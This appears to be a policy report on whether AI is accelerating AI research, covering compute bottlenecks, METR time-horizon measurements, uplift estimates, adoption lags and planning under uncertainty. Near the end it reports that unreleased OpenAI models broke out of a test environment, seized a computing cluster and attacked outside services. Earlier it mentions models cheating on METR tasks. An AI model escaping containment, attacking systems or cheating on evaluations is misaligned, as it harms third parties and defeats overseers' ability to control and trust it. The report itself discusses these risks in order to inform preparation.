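A new idea for improving a model is of little use until someone tests it, and most tests involve training at least a small model. AI can produce ideas and code within hours, but it can't add chips that fast. If researchers already have more experiments than their chips can run, automated researchers will mostly add to the backlog.

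Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists a shortage of compute among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by better software alone. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant labour wouldn't speed up research enormously. But an Anthropic researcher told METR that slow coding used to limit the number of experiments too.

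Automated researchers also need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the compute that runs experiments, the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that trains the finished model. A shortage of any of the three could weaken the feedback loop. A company can move chips between these uses, but chips running automated researchers aren't available for experiments at the same time.

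### Substitutes and complements

How much a shortage matters depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. Economists describe this with a production function, an equation that converts amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Let Y be research output, L labour and C the compute for experiments, and set all three to 1 at the start. The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

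Y = L^a × C^(1−a)

If a is 0.5, labour and compute are equally important. Nine times the labour with the same compute then gives √9 = 3 times the research output. A hundred times the labour gives ten times the output, so each additional unit of labour adds less than the one before but always adds something.

The other function has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). It adds a number, σ, for how easily one input can replace the other:

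Y = [a × L^ρ + (1−a) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company short of one can get by with more of the other. When σ is below 1 they are complements, like buses and drivers. At exactly 1 the equation becomes Cobb-Douglas. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights it simplifies to Y = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/C). Nine times the labour then gives only 1.8 times the output, and no amount of labour gives more than 2. (This is Amdahl's law for a job in which half the work can't speed up.)

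The table uses equal weights and keeps compute fixed:

| σ | Output from 9 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour | Labour needed to double output | Labour needed to triple output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4.2 times | None | 3.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3 times | None | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.9 | 2.8 times | 512 times | 4.2 times | 10.5 times |
| 0.7 | 2.3 times | 5 times | 5.4 times | 26 times |
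| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | Impossible | Impossible |

Any σ below 1 puts a mathematical ceiling on what labour can achieve, but that would not necessarily stop an explosion, as people sometimes assume. At 0.9 the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter for years, while at 0.5 research would come close to it almost immediately. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If labour had a weight of 70%, the ceiling at 0.5 would rise from 2 to about 3.3.

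### Working backwards from a doubled pace

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. The day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) worked out how much faster the company's researchers would have to be working to cause the doubling.

Researchers speed up only the algorithmic part of progress. If algorithms used to contribute half of all progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives the same range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

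Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which the two are about equally important, so the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, hiring more researchers and adding compute offset this and kept progress steady. Researchers are now using up the easier ideas sooner, so they need more labour just to hold the new pace. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply the rest. Cotra therefore puts the uplift at perhaps 10 by now, though it could be substantially more or less.

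An uplift of 10 in this sense means that every researcher does ten days' worth of thinking, reading and typing each day. This is much more than a tenfold increase in staff, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people. The figure is close to the average of 12 in the staff's emoji polls, though those are weak evidence.

The answer depends heavily on the production function, including how easily labour can replace compute (the elasticity of substitution, σ). If σ is 0.7, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes an uplift of 5 to 26, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. If σ is 0.5, unlimited labour could barely double the speed of algorithmic progress, and the upper part of Cotra's range would be impossible. If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic's compute for experiments grew only at its usual rate, σ must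 be above 0.5.

But the true acceleration could be smaller. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3. If algorithms contribute half of progress, they would be improving 1.6 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 2.6 under Cobb-Douglas, or 4 if σ is 0.5. Both uplifts are believable, so a measurement at the low end of METR's range would not settle the question.

Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but compute for experiments is separate. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI made researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to increase their experimental compute in proportion. Accounting for that increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. In Cotra's equation, tripling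 the compute for experiments relative to its old trend would cut the uplift needed for a threefold speed-up from 9 to 3.

Tadepalli's argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, because the company has not published how its research compute grew over the year. AI's share of the progress is also open to some debate. If a company buys more experiments because AI has made them easier to design and code, AI is partly responsible for the extra progress. But that progress would still depend on a supply of chips that AI can't increase at will.

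### Working forwards from the amount of code

Kwa (2026) estimated the uplift from the eightfold increase in the code that each Anthropic contributor merges. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a Cobb-Douglas function for code and other work gives an uplift of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa also tried a CES function in which σ measures how well code can replace other research work, such as planning and interpreting results, rather than how well labour can replace compute. The answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 for values of σ from 0.5 to 2. If code and other work are strong complements, researchers would have shifted their time towards the other work, so AI would have had to make coding at least 23 times faster to produce eight times the code. If they are substitutes, researchers would have spent most of the day coding, and a fivefold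 gain in coding speed would be enough. The two effects happen to almost cancel when code output rises about eightfold.

The result depends more on how valuable the code is. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, and correcting for the middle of that range lowers the uplift to about 2. Kwa settled on 2.5 as a central guess for coding agents alone, but noted that others at METR disagreed.

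Part of the gap between 2.5 and Cotra's 10 arises because Kwa's code figures are from the second quarter of 2026, while METR's assessment ran until late October. In Cotra's equation, an uplift of 2.5 makes algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.3. The overall figure is close to the speed-up of 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues assumed for May in one of their calculations. Their November figure of 1.7 would require an uplift of roughly 4 to 6, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. The uplift would have had to about double in half a year, which is fast, but the staff's own estimates tripled between March and October.

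Kwa also left out any help from AI with work other than coding. If AI made that work even 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

Kwa and Cotra also convert labour into progress differently. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays constant, doubling that speed takes a labour uplift of about 3.5. Kwa compares this directly with Anthropic's threshold for doubled overall progress, whereas Cotra adds a step because better algorithms are only part of that progress. Anyone comparing published uplift figures needs to check whether they include this step.

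### Evidence on whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is still the most direct attempt to measure σ for AI research. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, they could presumably substitute one for the other.

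In the basic version of the model, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. If that estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would be a minor obstacle.

The second version assumes that researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. The relevant quantity is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train a leading model. Leading models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without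 extra experiments.

The two results conflict because they measure compute differently, and the data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The fixed ratio weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

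The first version has weaknesses too. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduces σ from 2.58 to 1.49, and a different way of calculating the price of compute reduces it to 0.89. The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest combination of staff and compute, which a company can't do if it can't hire the researchers it wants or get enough chips. Nearly all the data come from before AI did much of the research, so they show how well people could replace compute. AI agents might do it better or worse.

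Later work has not resolved the conflict. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still describe the evidence on compute as mixed. Tadepalli's October model, in which 49% of simulations led to an explosion, leaves out experimental compute. If experiments are a tight bottleneck, that share is too high.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the whole feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labour, an approach that avoids estimating σ. By their calculation, this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared and has been rising lately. They published this rough calculation in September, before METR's assessment.

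Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a few numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the share of research spending that goes to staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies report how they allocate compute. Several years of such data would be far more useful here than Anthropic's one-week snapshot, because it would replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

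### Getting more out of each experiment

People who expect rapid progress reply that researchers can run smaller experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute of a full training run reliably predicts the result at full size, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute it would have used for one full run. AI that is better than people at making such predictions would have much the same effect as adding more compute for experiments.

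The gain from small tests is limited if the predictions don't improve. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed ability to learn from small tests increases the number of useful experiments once but leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. Better algorithms don't help in that model either. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the leading models more capable for the same compute, so a test on a near-frontier model still uses the same share of the company's chips. The predictions would have to keep improving, especially for changes that mainly help large models.

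Choosing experiments better also saves compute, so research judgement can partly substitute for it. Suppose one in twenty of a team's experiments leads to an improvement. If AI could discard half of the failures in advance without losing any successes, the team would get nearly twice as many improvements from the same chips. AI can also stop failing runs early and find bugs before they waste a run.

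The savings can't continue forever, because a team that already picks only good experiments has nothing left to discard. Nobody has measured how far the leading companies are from that point. OpenAI's experiments have grown slowly compared with its token use, which may reflect a shortage of compute, or may reflect researchers using AI to choose fewer and better experiments.

### How fast the supply of compute is growing

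The stock of chips is also growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The chip company Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, in one quarter of 2026.

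The leading AI companies have been increasing their spending faster than that. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Some of this compute serves customers, so research may not get a constant share of it.

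Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6 a year, even if labour stays the same. If compute grew eightfold in two years while the labour uplift reached 3.5, the combined input would be about five times as large. Progress would speed up by less than that, because part of the extra input would go into finding harder ideas, and the old pace already depended on growing compute.

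If compute and labour are strong complements, unlimited AI labour would give research a single large boost, after which its pace would depend on how fast companies could add chips. Progress could still be quick by ordinary standards, but it couldn't keep accelerating unless the supply of chips did too.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that a more productive economy could pay for more compute, which would loosen the constraint. They also warn that shortages of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could tighten it. Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year by the autumn of 2026, and two more years of fourfold annual growth would take that to about $640 billion. If AI takes over most of the research within the next year or two, it will probably do so while compute is still growing fast. If that takes until the 2030s, chips may be considerably harder to add.

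## Whether success on tests carries over to real research and the wider economy

Most of the evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from tasks with clear answers, including much of the evidence behind METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic has doubled. Progress may be slower on work where good results are hard to tell from bad ones, which includes much of AI research and much of what teachers, nurses and managers do. Progress could therefore be fast on tests but slower in research, or fast in both but slower in the rest of the economy.

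### How METR measures time horizons

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs to know how long each test task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers rescore any runs in which it cheated. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a curve to the results. One way to write it is:

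Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points imply a β of about 0.8. If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks. Length is also only part of what makes a task hard. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

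GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, had a time horizon of under ten minutes. Later figures come from METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*:

| Model | When METR published a figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
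| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Time horizons are also doubling faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the latest models. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would reach around 24 hours by the end of the year, and Opus 4.6 was halfway there within weeks.

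The recent figures are much less precise than the early ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they took people rather than timing them. By May 2026, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Its November update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The last row of the table is therefore based on a different set of tasks than the rows above it.

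Outside analysis suggests that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper.

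*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth around 2024 may have been easier to achieve for this reason, which makes the growth since then more impressive.

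It is also hard to tell how much more capable a model with a longer time horizon is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. A model with twice the time horizon isn't twice as capable in any clear sense, so whether progress is accelerating depends partly on the choice of scale.

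### Why long, messy tasks are hard to test

METR's tasks are tidier than most work because each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. Real work relies on earlier conversations, unwritten rules and familiarity with a project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

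Longer tasks tend to be messier. METR counts a task as long only if its later steps depend on the earlier ones, as when each repair to a complex system exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Tasks that take several weeks also offer more reasonable ways to proceed, and more than one result may be acceptable. To test AI on such work, METR would have to pay experts for weeks at a time, then pay other experts to judge what they and the AI had produced.

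Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers, a reading METR rejects. An AI with an eight-hour time horizon can do about half of the tidy programming tasks that take a newcomer a day, and METR expects time horizons for other kinds of work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

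In November 2026 Naam compared the benchmark trend with data on real work inside two AI companies. METR has not measured every model, so Naam estimated the time horizons of the companies' models from their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the time horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were too high by factors of 111 and 114. The real-task figure for Google comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

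Naam also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had a time horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI's published success rates offer a rough check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares of research tasks that agents completed without human help, shown in the first two rows below. The other rows come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, treating every task in a group as if its length were near the middle of the group's range.

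| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his figure for OpenAI looks about right. But the 50% time horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is slightly slower than on METR's tests. The 80% time horizon barely changed. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Naam bases his conclusion that real-world progress is far slower than forecast on the 80% figures.

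The calculation is fragile, especially for 80% success, because all the data come from tasks of two hours or more. If agents had completed 44% of the shorter tasks in October instead of 46%, the implied 80% time horizon would be about 9 minutes.

Part of the gap may come from how the companies and METR measure task length. METR times people who are new to the project, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the code and can do the same work much faster. If newcomers take five times as long as insiders, a 33-fold gap shrinks to less than sevenfold. For its September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier, rather than timing people, to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed some of the messiest work and made the agents look better.

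Naam's essay lists three objections from critics: that the capabilities index may not be the best basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The third could explain a lot, because the comparison at 80% success is very sensitive to a few impossible tasks. Suppose 15% of real tasks are impossible because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. An agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% overall. With GPT-5's curve, the 80% time horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than 5, while the 50% time horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to about 88.

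According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, and people disagree about what the gap means. One interpretation is that real research follows the benchmark trend with a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest doubling time, and the delay will stay that long if the gap stays the same size. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues, forecasts based on benchmarks will become steadily less accurate. Seven months of data from one company can't show which is happening, particularly because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve.

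### Evidence on research judgement

An AI agent that can finish a week-long project still needs someone to choose a worthwhile one. METR's November update tested this kind of judgement, partly by asking models to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. But the designs have improved from clearly below METR's standard a year earlier to around the borderline for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

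The CRUX study by Narayanan's group, which he cites on aisnakeoil, also found AI agents short of judgement in open-ended research. Both results fit METR's finding that Anthropic's AI still needs people for the most important parts of training a model. They are consistent with a doubled pace, because people can supply the judgement while AI speeds up the rest, but they are evidence against assuming that AI's judgement will improve as quickly as its coding. Companies improve coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and reliable grade for each attempt. A research direction may take a year to grade, and even then a project may have failed for reasons unrelated to the direction chosen.

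Judgement is also harder to track. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without clear answers to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters predicting when AI will match the best human researchers may therefore have good data on its engineering skill but little on its judgement.

### From AI research to other jobs

An AI that excelled at AI research wouldn't automatically be able to do other jobs, partly because current models have low sample efficiency, meaning they learn less from each example than people do. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by age thirteen, while companies train leading models on more than ten trillion.

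Low sample efficiency matters little in programming, since the internet is full of code and a computer can set and grade millions of exercises. It matters far more in a job such as settling insurance claims, where the relevant examples are in one company's files, which may not record why an experienced clerk distrusted a particular invoice. An AI could excel at designing neural networks and still lack this knowledge.

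Some learning also has to happen in sequence. A school that changes how it teaches reading may have to wait until the end of the year to see the results, which should guide its next attempt. A thousand copies of an AI could design a thousand reading programmes at once, and a thousand schools could try them, but ten year-long rounds, each building on the last, would still take ten years. AI researchers can often test an idea on a small model within hours, so they can fit many more rounds into a year.

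Epoch AI found some evidence that recent gains are uneven. It found an acceleration on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies can grade answers automatically. It found none on the fourth, which tests models without outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be weaker for work that is hard to check.

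METR's follow-up work found that time horizons on other kinds of tasks were growing exponentially, much as they were in software, but from different levels. A field that is 100 times behind software needs between six and seven doublings to reach software's present level, which takes two years if time horizons double every 3.6 months and nearly four if they double every seven. This suggests that other fields are behind software but still improving, though METR could only measure tasks that can be scored.

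Automated researchers could also work on sample efficiency itself. People learn from so few examples that large improvements must be possible, and a model that could learn a job as a new employee does would need much less data in advance. Such a breakthrough would do more to spread AI through the economy than another rise in coding scores. Work with slow feedback would still improve more gradually, since it could still take a school year, for example, to see whether a teaching method works.

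### Why adoption can lag behind capability

A company may have good reasons not to use an AI that can do the work, and the main one is often that the AI is not reliable enough. If a case has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it handles only 36% of cases without a mistake. Checking every case might cost as much as doing it by hand. OpenAI's figures suggest that reliability is improving more slowly than the ability to do long tasks. Businesses that need low error rates may therefore notice less progress than AI researchers, who can rerun a failed experiment.

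Companies may also need to reorganise before they benefit much from a new technology. In 1990 the economist Paul David described how factories adopted electricity. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. A hospital that adopts AI may have to change its records, staffing and rules about who is responsible for a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on delays like these in their account of AI as a normal technology.

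But past delays may be a poor guide to AI. A capable AI could help redesign the organisation that uses it, whereas electric motors couldn't rearrange a factory. Many workers also have access to AI through a browser, so a better model can reach them almost immediately. The delays seem likely to shrink most where one person can decide to use the AI and check its work, and least where a mistake is expensive or the law requires a human decision.

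Because of these delays, employment figures are a poor guide to how quickly jobs will change over the next few years. A small fall in one occupation could begin a rapid decline or a slow one, and AI may not have caused all of it. The figures also partly reflect decisions companies made before the latest agents existed. If adoption takes several years, employment would look fairly normal even during a sharp acceleration in AI research.

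### Which combinations remain plausible

AI capabilities would improve slowly and affect society slowly only if the recent acceleration faded and the delays in adoption persisted. This looks unlikely over the next year or two, since time horizons are still growing quickly both on METR's tests and at OpenAI. It becomes more plausible in the 2030s if companies can no longer add chips at the present rate.

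AI could also affect the economy quickly while its capabilities improve slowly. Most organisations have not yet adapted to the models of late 2026, so they could change a great deal even if no better model appeared. Cheaper models and better software around them would be enough to give other organisations abilities that AI companies already have.

Fast AI progress is most plausibly followed by fast effects where the work is digital and easy to check, as in programming. Effects could also come quickly in cybersecurity, because attackers can use a new model without waiting for their victims to adopt anything. For the whole economy to change quickly, AI would also have to become far more reliable and learn from far fewer examples, and institutions would have to change unusually quickly. The evidence doesn't rule this out, but it supports it less strongly than it supports fast progress in AI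 research alone.

Fast progress with slow effects fits the current evidence best. AI companies are speeding up their own work, while Epoch AI has described the effect on the wider economy as muted. But that effect may grow suddenly. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously inside the companies, with few visible signs until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them and have a very large impact. A government that watched only jobs and productivity would have little warning of this.

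## Why uncertainty about speed is a reason to plan for several trajectories

Governments have to decide how to prepare before they know how fast AI will progress. The case for preparing for several trajectories at once depends on four claims. Informed people disagree about the speed of progress, and new evidence may not settle their disagreement in time. Governments are likely to get less warning than they need to act, and preparing too little could do far more harm than preparing too much.

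Governments could adopt a simpler policy if any of these claims were false. If experts agreed, governments could follow them. If decisive evidence were on its way, governments could wait for it. If governments could act within weeks, they could wait for the first signs of trouble. If wrongly planning for fast progress did about as much harm as wrongly planning for slow progress, they could plan only for the trajectory that looked more likely.

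The forecasts clearly show the disagreement. Economists give rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance, and one superforecaster gives it 49%. The other three claims need more support.

### The workshop of July 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* partly to find out what evidence could settle the matter. The closed-door workshop lasted a day and a half and, according to Toner and colleagues, drew participants from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Both of the best-known camps were represented, by Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Sayash Kapoor. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kathleen Fisher, who had run an office at the US defence research agency DARPA, also took part.

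Participants differed widely on how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that this justified preparing straight away. They worried that as AI did more of the research, people would understand and oversee less of it and have less time to notice and respond to problems. They also wanted much better data on how far companies had automated their research, but disagreed about whether the law should require companies to share it. The discussions produced no firm policy recommendations. The participants were invited specialists, so their views can't be taken as those of experts in general, but they do show that people can doubt an explosion will happen and still favour preparing for one.

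Their most discouraging conclusion was that new data might not resolve the disagreement, since each side could dismiss contrary results as temporary or atypical. Even if no bottleneck has appeared, the evidence is ambiguous, because research may not have reached it yet.

Such evidence changes few minds because it is almost as likely under one view as under the other. An observation should shift the odds between two views only if it is more likely under one than under the other. Suppose faster coding had a 90% chance of appearing if an explosion was coming, and an 80% chance if progress was going to level off. Someone who started at even odds should then raise their estimate of the chance of an explosion only to about 53%.

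Outsiders might also miss an acceleration, because most of what the public knows about automated research comes from what companies choose to publish. According to Toner and colleagues, this information is patchy because companies have little incentive to collect data that nobody requires, much of that data is commercially sensitive, and companies may prefer to publish whatever attracts investors. Hiring figures wouldn't help much, because a company could sideline its researchers before it stopped employing them. As of January 2026, new transparency rules in California and the European Union did little to reveal how much AI research companies had automated.

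### What the evidence of November 2026 changed

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled changed minds. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. The workshop's conclusion was therefore somewhat too pessimistic, since people who already had plenty of benchmark scores changed their views after seeing a measurement taken inside a company.

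The two camps are still not much closer together. Cotra pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Two weeks later, METR published its tests of research judgement, and Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports. Each reaction fits what that person's camp already believed, and the data so far are consistent with both views.

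One estimate can't show whether the acceleration will compound. Suppose that by late 2027 Anthropic's pace has either stayed at twice the old rate or doubled again to four times. If METR's measurements were still as uncertain as this year's range of 1.3 to 3, an estimate of four would be compatible with anything from 2.6 to 6, which still overlaps slightly with this year's range. If the pace had doubled again, the company would have made nearly three years of progress at the old pace within that one year, compared with two years if the pace had stayed the same. A second measurement would be valuable, but much of the change that governments wanted to be warned about would already have happened.

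### How much warning governments might get

Anthropic's progress began to speed up around October 2025. In August 2026, according to the US think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), Epoch AI's independent benchmarks still showed no recent speed-up. METR published its estimate in November, about a year after the acceleration began. The public had this outside assessment by then only because Anthropic agreed to give METR access.

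Anthropic's own threshold for fast progress also gave little warning. The company's safety policy sets this threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

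Legislation usually takes much longer than this. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. If a measure takes two years to set up and the first clear warning comes one year before the measure is needed, a government has to start a year before the warning, while experts still disagree about the evidence.

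Governments would have more time if automated research took years to affect the outside world, as some workshop participants expected. Governments can also do some things quickly, such as asking a company for information. But Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### What each mistake would cost

If progress is fast and governments have not prepared, attackers could gain new abilities before defenders can respond. IFP also worries that companies could lose control of their models, or that one company could gain far too much power. Some of these problems have already begun to appear at the current pace of progress. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform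 Hugging Face.

If governments prepare for fast progress and it doesn't come, they will have wasted money and perhaps delayed useful technology. This can do serious harm, for example to patients who need a cure that a rule delays by a year. Governments can usually reverse such mistakes by repealing a rule or closing a programme, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is released. However, emergency powers and new agencies can outlast the reasons for creating them.

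Even a government that knew the speed of progress would need to prepare for several outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the year 2026 was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, but few foresaw how attached users would become to AI companions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, the ability to absorb and adapt to surprises, over what they call "the false comfort of prediction".

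### Risk and deep uncertainty

A car insurer can't tell which drivers will crash, but it can use past claims to estimate how many will and set a price. Governments planning for AI have no comparable record because there have been no intelligence explosions.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how good or bad each outcome would be. All three are in dispute for AI. People disagree about whether labour can replace compute in research, how likely rapid progress is, and how to weigh earlier cures against a greater chance of disaster.

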